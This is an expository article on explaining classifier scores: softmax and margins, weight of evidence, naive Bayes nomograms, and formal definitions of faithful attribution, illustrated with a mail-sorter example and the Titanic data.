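# Faithful explanations of class scores: reporting the evidence a classifier used

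## Class scores, features and the kinds of explanation

A classifier is a computer program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes. A spam filter has two classes, while a program that names the object in a photograph may have a thousand. Many classifiers compute a number for every class, called the class score, and then choose the class with the highest score. An explanation of a class score lists the things in the input that pushed it up or down, and by how much. People have wanted such lists for decades. MYCIN, a research program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could report which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most present-day classifiers learn how to compute scores from labelled examples instead of using rules written by a person, so it takes more work to find out which parts of an input mattered, and further work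 to check that the list is right.

### From a letter to three scores

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives sorting mail as an early example of classification, and an imaginary mail sorter is enough to show how class scores work. Customers write to a company about bills, deliveries and goods they want to send back, so the sorter has three classes: Billing, Delivery and Returns.

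A feature is a property of the input that the classifier or its explanation refers to, such as a word, a measurement, an image region or a named concept. This sorter has only two features, the presence of the word "refund" and the presence of "late". Each class has a starting score that is the same for every letter. Each word present then adds its contribution, a signed amount that may differ from class to class. For a letter that contains both words, the sum is as follows.

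| | Billing | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| "refund" adds | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| "late" adds | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Class score | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| exp(class score) | 3.32 | 7.39 | 12.18 |
| Probability (previous row divided by its total, 22.89) | 0.145 | 0.323 | 0.532 |

The letter goes to Returns. The last two rows are the work of the softmax, the formula that turns all the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. A class score is not itself a probability, since nothing keeps it between 0 and 1 and it can be negative. Write z_k for the score of class k, K for the number of classes, and exp(z) for the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Then

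P(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Softmax suits a problem in which each letter belongs to exactly one class. Some letters don't: a customer may complain about a late parcel and a wrong bill on the same page. For such cases the designer drops the softmax and puts each score through a sigmoid of its own:

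P(label k applies) = 1 / [1 + exp(−z_k)]

The same three scores would then give 0.769 for Billing, 0.881 for Delivery and 0.924 for Returns. These add up to far more than one because each belongs to a separate yes-or-no question. Google's *Neural networks*, a course page on problems with several classes, has a similar example with a picture of a pear. A network with separate sigmoids gives 0.34 for apple, 0.18 for orange, 0.84 for pear and 0.07 for grape, a total of 1.43. With a softmax, pear gets 0.63 and the four numbers sum to one. The page rules out softmax for a bowl that holds both apples and oranges.

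Engineers often call a class score a logit when it feeds a softmax or a sigmoid. The name is exact for a single sigmoid because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the number that went into the sigmoid. The name is less exact for a softmax over three or more classes. Returns, for example, has a class score of 2.5, but its log odds against the other two classes together are only about 0.13.

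The contributions in the table look like constants because each word is either present or absent. More generally, a linear classifier stores a weight for each feature, and the feature's contribution is that weight times its value. Readers of an explanation need to distinguish weights from contributions, as an example from Jurafsky and Martin shows. They score a film review for "positive" using six features. The review has three words from a list of positive words, each with a weight of 2.5, and two from a list of negative words, each with a weight of −5.0, so the two features contribute +7.5 and −10.0. The logarithm of the review's length has a weight of only 0.7, but its value is 4.19, so it contributes about 2.9, the second-largest positive contribution. Exclamation marks have a weight of 2.0 but contribute nothing because the review has none. The total score is 0.833, which the sigmoid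 converts to a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive.

A classifier with more than two classes needs a separate weight for each feature in each class. In the textbook's three-class version, an exclamation mark has a weight of 3.5 for positive reviews, 3.1 for negative ones and −5.3 for neutral ones. It is therefore evidence of strong feeling, but it barely helps to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

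### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose a clerk sees the letter arrive in Returns and wants to know why. She could mean why the Returns score is 2.5. She could mean why the probability is 0.532. Or she could mean why the letter went to Returns and not to Delivery, which was the runner-up. The last of these concerns the margin, the difference between two class scores, which decides which of the two classes is preferred. The two words have different effects depending on what she meant:

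| | Returns score | Returns probability | Returns minus Delivery | Returns minus Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of "refund" | +2.0 | +0.371 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Effect of "late" | +0.5 | −0.066 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The probability column compares the full letter with the same letter minus that one word.)

"Refund" supports Returns whichever quantity is being explained, but the effect of "late" depends on the quantity. It raises the Returns score by 0.5, so it counts in favour of Returns in a breakdown of that score. It also raises the Delivery score by 1.5, so it counts against choosing Returns over Delivery by a full point, though it counts in favour of choosing Returns over Billing. The probability of Returns is lower with the word in the letter (0.532) than without it (0.598). All of these figures are correct, so an explanation that prints "late: +0.5" without naming the quantity it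 breaks down will mislead some readers. A higher Returns score does not by itself mean a higher probability, since adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The same thing happens with real image classifiers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, gives the example of a photograph containing both a passenger car and a locomotive. When the researchers explained the raw score for "passenger car", both vehicles appeared to support it. When they explained the log odds of "passenger car" against all the other classes, the locomotive became evidence against it, because it supports a rival class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) covers the related result that tracing a prediction back from the softmax probability instead of the class score gives a weighted contrast with the other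 classes, even if the user didn't ask for one.

The difference between explaining a class score and explaining a choice between classes is easy to see when the classes are similar. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports that explaining an Alaskan Malamute by itself produced something closer to a generic dog, and that the explanation improved once the method contrasted the breed with the Siberian Husky. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) distinguish two questions, "why P?" and "why P rather than Q?", and answer the second by breaking down the margin between the two class scores. Their features are visual concepts, recurring patterns that an algorithm extracts from the network's internal activity. When they broke down the margin between beagle and English foxhound, one of the ten concepts they had extracted for beagles favoured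 the foxhound. Several others raised both scores, as one would expect of anything hound-like, so their effects partly cancelled in the margin. A user who saw only the list for "beagle" could have taken all ten as reasons for preferring beagle.

Some classifiers are designed to keep different kinds of explanation separate. *ECSEL* (2026) describes one that learns a readable formula for each class. The paper derives separate results for how a feature changes a class score, how it shifts the competition between classes, and how it contributed to a particular prediction.

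### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

Researchers in this field use the terms "interpretability", "explanation" and "attribution" loosely, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) suggest tidier definitions in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They define interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation is a broad category that includes rules, similar past cases and accounts of what would have changed the result. Attribution is narrower and means dividing a single prediction into one contribution per feature, as both tables above do. For a problem with several classes, they divide the class score before the softmax.

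The letter sorter needs no extra procedure to find the contributions, because the terms in its table are the ones the program adds up. It is an explanation-bearing classifier, meaning that it was built to give each class score together with the terms that produced it.

Such classifiers need not be small. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the property into Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. (A language model is a classifier too: each word in its vocabulary is a class, and predicting a word means scoring them all.) They placed a layer of named concepts between the main network and the output, so that the score of every candidate word is a sum,

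class score = contributions of the concepts + residual

where the residual is whatever no concept accounts for. The sum is exact. Underneath it, however, sits an ordinary neural network that works out how strongly each concept is present, and nobody can read that part off the page. Madsen and colleagues are open about this: they offer a guarantee for specified questions about an output, and do not claim that a person can understand the entire model.

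An opaque model, such as a large ensemble of decision trees or an ordinary neural network, has no readable terms. If the company replaced its sorter with one, the new model might still output 2.5 for Returns, but there would be no column of contributions to look up. Someone who wanted them would have to compute them after training by a separate method, and the result would be a post-hoc explanation. The simplest method is to delete "late", run the model again and note how much the score changes. Other methods measure how steeply the score changes when a feature changes slightly, or fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one near the case being explained.

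The choice of method hardly matters for a linear score. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* gives a short proof that deleting features one at a time, following the slope from zero, and computing Shapley values (a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff) all return the feature's weight times its value, provided that zero stands for an absent feature. When the score is not a plain sum, the methods can disagree, and Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to assumptions that users rarely see. One such assumption concerns what replaces a removed feature. A letter is still a letter without the word "late", but a photograph with a grey square over the dog's head may resemble nothing in the training data, and its score may reflect the classifier's response to the square more than the importance of the head.

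Madsen and colleagues press this objection against post-hoc methods in general. They argue that ordinary training rewards only correct predictions, so there is no reason to expect the finished model to contain parts that a later method could read correctly. They are making the case for their own design, and they concede that each post-hoc method can in principle succeed, though without a guarantee. That seems about right. The weak point of a post-hoc list is its faithfulness, meaning how correctly it describes the way the model produced its output, and someone has to test that on each model.

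### One case or the whole model

The word rows in the sorter's table apply to every letter the company receives, so they describe the whole model. The explanation of one letter is a selection of those rows. In a classifier this simple, an explanation of the whole model and an explanation of one letter are almost the same.

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) describes a neural network that generates new weights for every input, with a separate set for each class. Each class score is still a weighted sum of the features, so a reader can see how much each feature contributed to the score for a given input. But because the weights change from one input to the next, no single table of weights covers all inputs.

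For models like that, and for opaque ones, a description of the whole model has to come from many single cases. The 2020 review describes two ways to do this. One adds up the contributions over a dataset, or over groups of similar cases and related features. The other clusters the explanations themselves, which can reveal, for example, that a model relies on the background instead of the object. Averaging can hide a feature's effect. If "late" adds 0.5 to a score in half the letters and subtracts 0.5 in the rest, its mean contribution is zero, although it affected every score. Visser and colleagues define both a signed average and an average of absolute sizes, which would be 0.5 for "late".

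The explanation a person needs depends on their task. The clerk checking a doubtful letter wants the contributions for that letter, and probably the comparison with Delivery. An engineer looking for a fault wants to see many cases side by side. One image recogniser, reported in 2017, had learned to identify horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on horse pictures, and a single explanation showing the tag could easily have been dismissed as a fluke. Someone contesting an outcome, such as an applicant turned down by a credit model, learns little from the model's average behaviour and needs to know what counted in their own case, and against which alternative.

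Even a correct list of contributions does not show that applicant what to do next. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading contributions as causes in the world, a mistake they consider a major source of misinterpretation when the stakes are high. For example, a customer who crosses out the word "late" changes the sorter's scores but not when the parcel arrives.

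## Weight of evidence and the splitting of a score into contributions

"Refund" adds 2.0 to the Returns score in the letter sorter's table, but a reader can only compare that 2.0 with the other numbers in the table. Statisticians use a measure that keeps its meaning from one model to the next. The weight of evidence measures how far an observation should shift belief from one hypothesis towards another. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878, and the statistician I. J. Good popularised it from 1950 onwards. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) turned it into a method for explaining classifiers.

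### A fever and the odds of flu

Good's definition uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis h are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.10 is the same as odds of 1:9. Write O(h) for the odds before seeing some evidence e, and O(h | e) for the odds afterwards. Then

weight of evidence = log [ O(h | e) / O(h) ]

The weight is positive if the evidence favours h, negative if it counts against h, and zero if it leaves the odds where they were. A second definition looks at how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis:

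weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

Bayes' rule shows that the two are equal. It gives P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e), and the same formula with "not h" in place of h. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(e) and leaves

O(h | e) = O(h) × P(e | h) / P(e | not h)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

posterior log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it.

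Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and 100 of them have flu, so the prior odds of flu are 1:9. Of the patients with flu, 80% have a fever, compared with 40% of the rest. A fever is therefore twice as probable with flu as without it, and its weight is log 2, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. The odds for a patient with a fever become 2:9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 0.18. Counting patients gives the same result, since 80 patients with flu and 360 without it have a fever, and 80 out of 440 is 0.18.

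In an epidemic, when half the patients have flu, the same fever raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability to 0.67, but its weight is still log 2. The prior and the evidence are kept apart because a fever can be sound evidence for flu even in a patient who probably doesn't have it. Psychologists have found that people, including experts, tend to neglect the prior, which is called the base rate fallacy. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues object that many explanation methods break down only the final probability, which already combines the prior and the evidence.

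A normal temperature is also evidence, with a weight of log(0.2/0.6), or −1.10, which divides the odds by three. In this example, a normal temperature counts against flu more strongly than a fever counts in favour of it.

Good also showed that the measure has to be a logarithm if it is to meet three conditions. It must depend only on how probable the evidence is under h and under not-h, it must determine the posterior when combined with the prior, and its values for separate pieces of evidence must add up. Only the weight of evidence meets all three, apart from a constant factor that sets the unit. The third condition makes it attractive for explanations, because a reader can check that the contributions add up to the total.

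The alternative to h can be another specific hypothesis instead of "not h". A doctor can weigh flu against a cold by putting P(e | cold) in the denominator. For a classifier with a softmax, the log odds between two classes equal the margin between their scores. In the letter example, Returns scores 0.5 higher than Delivery, and ln(0.532/0.323) is 0.5. Contributions to a margin are therefore in the same unit as weight of evidence. Whether each one is also a weight of evidence depends on how the classifier arrived at it.

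### Three classifiers that add

A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature value occurs in each class of its training data. It assumes that the features are independent within a class. For example, it assumes that among patients with flu, those with a fever are as likely to have chills as those without. The probability of the whole input given the class is then a product of one factor per feature, so the log odds are the prior log odds plus one weight of evidence per feature, and each feature's weight of evidence is its contribution to the score.

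Možina, Demšar and colleagues worked through an example in *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier* (2004). Of the 2,201 people aboard the Titanic, 711 survived, so the prior log odds of survival are ln(711/1490), or −0.74. Their counts give these weights:

| | Survived | Died | Weight of evidence for survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 203 | 122 | +1.25 |
| Second class | 118 | 167 | +0.39 |
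| Third class | 178 | 528 | −0.35 |
| Crew | 212 | 673 | −0.42 |
| Child | 57 | 52 | +0.83 |
| Adult | 654 | 1,438 | −0.05 |
| Female | 344 | 126 | +1.74 |
| Male | 367 | 1,364 | −0.57 |

For a child in first class, the sum is −0.74 + 0.83 + 1.25 = 1.34, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.79.

Logistic regression, the kind of linear classifier that scored the film review, also produces a sum, but its starting score b and weights are fitted together to the training data rather than by counting each feature separately. Each contribution is an exact term of the log odds, but it may differ from the feature's weight of evidence. In the flu data, suppose a feature is 1 for a fever and 0 for a normal temperature. The starting score b is then the log odds for a patient without a fever, ln(1/27) or −3.30, and the weight for fever is ln 6, or 1.79. The total for a feverish patient is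 still −1.50, but the fever's contribution is 1.79 instead of the 0.69 it has in naive Bayes, because 1.79 compares a fever with a normal reading, while 0.69 compares it with not having taken the patient's temperature.

Subtracting the prior log odds from a logistic regression's total gives the weight of evidence of all the features together. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that dividing this weight among individual features requires further assumptions. The simplest are that the intercept b equals the prior log odds and that the features do not interact.

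A linear support vector machine places a boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible gap on either side. Its score is also a weighted sum, so it splits into contributions just as easily. However, the score reflects distance from the boundary rather than log odds, so a contribution of 0.69 does not mean that the odds double. Engineers often fit a sigmoid to the scores to obtain probabilities, which rescales every contribution by the same factor.

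### Early tools for displaying the sum

A nomogram is a printed chart that replaces a calculation with a few readings along a scale. Physicians were already using nomograms for logistic regression, particularly in cancer care, when Možina and colleagues drew one for naive Bayes. On their chart, each feature has a horizontal line with its values marked at their weights. To avoid decimals, they rescaled the largest weight, 1.74 for being female, to 100 points. A first-class ticket is then worth about 70 points and being a child slightly less than 50. The reader adds the points and finds the probability on a scale at the bottom.

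The length of a feature's line shows how much the feature can matter, and sex has the longest line on the Titanic chart. If the reader doesn't know a feature's value, that feature contributes nothing and leaves the prior unchanged. A logistic regression nomogram doesn't let the reader leave a value out, because zero already stands for one of the feature's values.

The chart can also show how uncertain each weight is. By the paper's formula, the weight for "child" is 0.83 ± 0.37 at 95% confidence. The margin is wide because there were only 109 children aboard. The margin for "adult" is about 0.02.

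A nomogram shows one class against all the rest, so a problem with many classes needs many charts. *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications*, by Szafron, Greiner and colleagues, puts the classes side by side. Molecular biologists used their web tool, Proteome Analyst, to predict a protein's function from terms in the database entries of similar proteins. Its naive Bayes classifier was trained on about 2,500 proteins and used 1,259 features. The tool drew one bar for each class and divided it into segments, one for each of a few selected features, one for all the remaining features and one for the prior. The lengths were base-2 logarithms, so each extra unit of length doubled the probability.

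For one protein from the bacterium *E. coli*, the bar for "transport and binding proteins" was about 45 units long and the bar for "cellular processes" about 43. A difference of two units makes the first class about four times as probable as the second, and the exact probabilities were 0.774 and 0.188. The term "inner membrane" contributed 8.1 units to the first class and 5.4 to the second, a difference of 2.7. A code for a protein family contributed 4.2 and 5.2, which on its own would have halved the odds of the first class against the second. The prior favoured the second class by about 0.3 units, because it had 357 training proteins and the first had 291.

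Only the differences between bars are meaningful, because Szafron and colleagues added constants to the logarithms to keep every segment from going negative and shortened all the leftover segments by the length of the smallest. Even a correct comparison of two segments can mislead. In the training data, 7 fatty acid metabolism proteins and 13 energy metabolism proteins carried the term "magnesium", but its segment was longer for fatty acid metabolism (8.2) than for energy metabolism (7.2). The energy class was nearly four times as large, so its 13 proteins were a smaller share. A biologist who saw only the segments might infer that more of the fatty acid proteins carried the term. The designers therefore split each segment into a part for the count and a part for the size of the class.

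A user could also view the training proteins behind a segment. While investigating the prediction for one *E. coli* protein, a colleague of the designers found three mislabeled yeast proteins in the training data, which a list of contributions alone would not have revealed.

The Alberta group's ExplainD extended this kind of display to other classifiers. *Visual Explanation of Evidence with Additive Classifiers* (Poulin, Eisner and colleagues, 2006) describes it as a framework for classifiers that add up evidence, with versions for naive Bayes, logistic regression and linear support vector machines. Users could view the evidence, change a feature to see the effect on the decision and, where the classifier allowed it, trace a contribution back to its source. The group ran ExplainD inside Proteome Analyst and offered a Python version for download.

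All of these tools report terms that the classifier had already added. In 2008 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a method for classifiers that don't add such terms. It estimates how the prediction would change if one feature were unknown. The program runs the classifier with each possible value of that feature and averages the predictions, giving common values more influence. The feature's weight of evidence is the difference in log odds between the original prediction and this average. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* describes software that Robnik-Šikonja later released for such explanations.

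Hiding one feature at a time can miss a feature's contribution when another feature is enough to produce the same prediction. For example, suppose a classifier predicts flu if either of two fields on a form contains "fever", and both fields do for a particular patient. Hiding either field leaves the prediction unchanged, so the method gives both a contribution of zero. This kind of failure led to methods that consider features in combination, such as the one Štrumbelj and Kononenko base on coalitional game theory in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications Using Game Theory*.

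### Counting the same fever twice

Naive Bayes errs in the opposite direction. Suppose a nurse enters "fever" on the admission form and a clerk copies it into a second field. Naive Bayes treats the fields as independent and adds log 2, or 0.69, for each. The odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and the probability of flu rises to 0.31, although the copy adds no information. The explanation will show two contributions of 0.69, which accurately reports what the model added but overstates the evidence that the patient has flu. Comparing the list with the program's arithmetic would not expose the error, because the model itself counts the fever twice.

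The Titanic data contain a milder case. Crew members were all adults and most were men, so "crew", "adult" and "male" carry some of the same information. Naive Bayes adds all three weights and gives a male crew member a survival probability of 0.14, but 24% of the whole crew survived, and the rate for male crew cannot have been much lower. When Možina and colleagues compared their chart with one for logistic regression, the only noticeable difference was the position of "crew", which they attributed to this overlap. The confidence intervals do not reflect the overlap, since they depend only on the amount of data.

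Logistic regression avoids the double counting because it fits all its weights together. Given two identical fever fields, it finds weights that add up to 1.79, but the data don't determine how to divide that total. The weights could be 1.79 and 0, about 0.90 each, or 5.00 and −3.21, and every patient would get the same prediction. In the last case, the explanation would show one copy of the fever as strong evidence against flu. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights during training, and a penalty on their squares favours the even split. The prediction for the patient is now right, but the individual contributions depend partly on the penalty.

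Weight of evidence has its own remedy, the chain rule of probability. It assesses the second piece of evidence in the light of the first:

total weight = log [ P(e1 | h) / P(e1 | not h) ] + log [ P(e2 | e1, h) / P(e2 | e1, not h) ]

If the first field contains "fever", the copy is certain to contain it too, whether or not the patient has flu. So the second ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, and the odds stay at 2:9.

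But each contribution now depends on the order of the features. Of the two fever fields, the one the program reads first gets the whole 0.69. The effect is less extreme with fever and chills. Suppose that 50% of flu patients have chills and 48% have both symptoms, while 20% of the other patients have chills and 16% have both. The fever rates are still 80% and 40%, and the prior odds are still 1:9.

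| | Fever | Chills | Total | Odds of flu | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 5:9 | 0.36 |
| Chain rule, fever first | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 3:9 | 0.25 |
| Chain rule, chills first | 0.18 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 3:9 | 0.25 |

Both versions of the chain rule give the correct probability, 0.25, but the main reason for it is fever in one order and chills in the other. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that the order can affect the values. They suggest following any known pattern of independence among the features, and otherwise choosing an order at random or sorting by the size of the weights. Another option is to average over all possible orders, which leads to Shapley values. None of these choices removes the problem. When two symptoms overlap, part of the evidence belongs to both, and reporting one number per symptom requires assigning that part to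 one of them or dividing it between them.

### Ruling out classes in steps

With two classes, one list of weights is enough to explain why the classifier chose one over the other. But a doctor's program may have to choose among a hundred thousand diseases, and a list of weights for flu against everything else would be of little use to the doctor. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues drew five design principles for a better format from research on how people explain things to one another. An explanation should be contrastive, giving the reasons for one class over another. It should be exhaustive, accounting for every class the model rejected. It should be modular, made of simple parts that build on each other, and it should use quantities that people easily understand. It should also be parsimonious, leaving out whatever matters little.

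*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, by Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues (2019), contains an earlier version of the list. That version had no principle about understandable quantities and instead required base rates to be presented separately from the evidence. The later paper still presents them separately, and argues that log odds suit human judgement, citing experiments in which people showed less bias when they answered in log odds than on a linear scale. This remains unsettled, since seven of the ten practitioners the team interviewed about its tool struggled with prior probabilities.

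The method rules out classes in steps. In the paper's example, a model has predicted flu. The first step compares all viral diseases with all bacterial ones, and the second compares flu with the other viral diseases. At each step the user sees the prior log odds, the weight of each feature and the total. If the classes have no natural grouping, the program searches for a set that contains the predicted class and has strong evidence in its favour, with a penalty for sets much larger or smaller than half of the remaining classes. Each step rules out roughly half of the remaining classes, so a thousand classes take about ten steps.

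The method also shortens each list by grouping features, and the chain rule allows any grouping. In the 2019 paper, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues sorted 30 measurements of breast tissue cells into ten groups and used a naive Bayes classifier to label samples benign or malignant. The classifier labelled one sample malignant. The prior and the cells' radius and area counted slightly against that label, but concavity and compactness counted very strongly in favour.

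If the list is still too long, the program can hide every weight between −2 and 2, a rule of thumb that the papers credit to Good. In natural logarithms, a weight of 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The fever's weight of 0.69 would be hidden, but five weights of that size add up to nearly 3.5, more than a single weight just above the threshold. A user who sees only the large weights therefore also needs to see the total.

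When an explanation compares sets of classes rather than single classes, the weight of evidence depends on the prior probabilities of the classes within each set. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu, 10% of those with colds and 40% of those with bacterial infections have a fever, and that flu and colds are the only viral diseases. If flu and colds are equally common, 45% of viral patients have a fever, and the weight of fever for "viral" against "bacterial" is +0.12. If colds are nine times as common as flu, the share falls to 17% and the weight to −0.86. Fever is then evidence against a viral disease, even though it is just as common in each disease as before. The first step of an explanation can therefore reverse when the ratio of flu to colds changes with the season.

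Calculating the weights also requires the probability of each feature given the class, which naive Bayes computes but most classifiers do not. For an opaque model, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues train a second model to estimate these probabilities, using the classifier's predictions as labels instead of the true classes. They tested the estimates on a naive Bayes classifier whose exact weights they knew. The estimates improved with more data and worsened gradually as the number of features grew. But the second model was also naive Bayes, so it made the same independence assumption as the classifier. They point out that the test therefore does not measure the error that arises when this assumption is false. For images, where neighbouring pixels depend heavily on one another, they think the method is limited by how well these probabilities can be estimated.

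## What makes an explanation faithful

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues train a second model to explain an opaque classifier. This model produces a tidy list of weights no matter how the classifier reached its decision, so a reader cannot tell from the list whether it is faithful to the classifier. Researchers agree on roughly what faithfulness means, but not on exactly what an explanation must get right.

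### Faithful and convincing are different things

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier papers had often conflated the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of explanations that are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful is the output of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Suppose the company attaches one to its letter sorter and trains it on notes that clerks made when they sorted by hand. For the letter containing "refund" and "late", the generator might write, "The customer wants to send the goods back." The note would be just as plausible if the sorter had chosen Returns because of the letter's length, and nothing in the generator's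 training rewarded it for matching the sorter's arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

The opposite is also possible. A natural language autoencoder has one part that puts a language model's internal state into words and another that rebuilds the state from those words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the possibility that the two parts come to share a private code, in which each word stands for some direction in the model's internal activity. The text would then record the state accurately, but nobody could read it.

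Because an explanation can sound right without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the highlights that looked sensible, even though every highlight was random.

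Some researchers hold built-in explanations to the same standard as post-hoc ones. Many researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on them. A neural network uses these weights to decide how much each word counts.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation that approximates a model loses information, so someone will always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. Their pessimism about perfect faithfulness applies more to approximations than to the letter sorter, whose list of contributions is exact.

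### The sign and the size of an effect

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) defines faithfulness mathematically. The theory covers continuous features, such as income or blood pressure, and differentiable classifiers, whose output changes smoothly enough to have a slope everywhere.

An explanation is qualitatively faithful if the numbers it gives to features have the right signs. When a feature's number is positive, a small increase in that feature must raise the probability of the class and a small decrease must lower it. The explanation is locally faithful if this holds only near the input, and globally faithful if it holds however far the feature moves.

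Global faithfulness is impossible for some classifiers. Suppose a health model computes the probability of illness as sigmoid(x²), where x is a measurement minus its normal value. At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers the probability to 0.50, but raising x to 1 increases the probability to 0.73. No single sign can describe the effect of raising x from −0.5, because the direction of the effect depends on how far x is raised. Such a model may still be well built, since both low and high blood pressure, for example, can be warning signs.

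Quantitative faithfulness concerns the size of the effect. Write C(x) for the probability of the class, s_i for the number that the explanation gives feature i, and h_i for a change in that feature. Potyka and colleagues require

C(x + h) = C(x) + h_1 s_1 + … + h_k s_k + error

where the error shrinks faster than the change h as h approaches zero. Only one set of numbers meets this requirement, the slopes of C with respect to each feature, which together make up the gradient. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition, because the formula is also how mathematicians define a gradient. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an effect could be defined in other ways.

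The choice matters for the film review, which has no exclamation marks. Their slope is positive because adding one would raise the score, but their contribution is zero. An explanation can be faithful about how the score would change without explaining what produced the present score.

This difference also affects how to read the paper's experiments. Potyka and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three datasets and compared the weights with the output of several explanation methods, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LIME, which fits a linear model near the case, scored between 0.976 and 1.000. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, scored 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272, from which they concluded that SHAP failed to capture the classifier's behaviour. But for a linear score, a Shapley value is usually the weight multiplied by the difference between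 the feature's value and its average. A feature with a positive weight and a below-average value therefore correctly gets a negative number. The low correlations show that SHAP's output is a poor guide to the weights, but they don't show that it gets the contributions wrong.

### Five conditions, applied to the letter

In an August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. They add three more conditions, nativeness, interpretation and coverage, and call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet all five. The letter sorter is simple enough to check against each condition.

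Nativeness means the things on the list take part in computing the score. The sorter looks up a number for "refund" and a number for "late" and adds them, so both words qualify. "The customer is angry" would not qualify, even if a clerk could reliably infer it from the letter, because the sorter never computes anger. Probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property out of a network's internal activity, can fail this test too. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

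Agreement means that the list predicts what happens when someone changes the input or an internal value. Let Δ be the observed change in the class score and Δ̂ the change predicted from the list alone. The condition is

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. For the sorter, the list predicts that deleting "late" will lower the Returns score by 0.5. Running the sorter again gives 2.0 instead of 2.5, so the error is zero. Now suppose that an opaque sorter also loses 2.0 when someone deletes "refund" and 0.5 when someone deletes "late", but loses only 2.1 when both words go. A list made from the single deletions predicts a loss of 2.5. Its error of 0.4 would pass with a tolerance of 0.5 and fail with a tolerance of 0.3.

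Validity means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. If some of the company's old letters contained only "refund" and others only "late", deleting one of the words produces a kind of letter the sorter was trained on. If every old letter contained both words or neither, deleting just one would fail the validity test, though agreement would remain perfect because the sorter would still add the same numbers. The old letters would determine only the pair's total of 2.5, and the split into 2.0 and 0.5 would be as arbitrary as the split between two identical fever fields.

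Interpretation means describing each item accurately. "The letter contains the word 'refund'" is an accurate description of the sorter's feature, but "The customer wants a refund" is not, because a letter that reads "I don't need a refund, but my parcel is late" receives the same 2.0.

Coverage means that the listed items account for at least a chosen fraction of the prediction, and that the explanation includes the remainder. The two words account for the whole Returns score of 2.5, because the starting score is zero. They account for only 1.5 of the Delivery score of 2.0, or 75%, and the other 0.5 comes from the starting score. An exact sum can still explain very little if the remainder is unreported or makes up nearly all of the score.

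Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. The grouping is useful because an explanation can give the right contribution for a concept but mislabel the concept. In one of their examples, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. The listed contribution may perfectly predict the effect of changing the concept, even though the name is incomplete.

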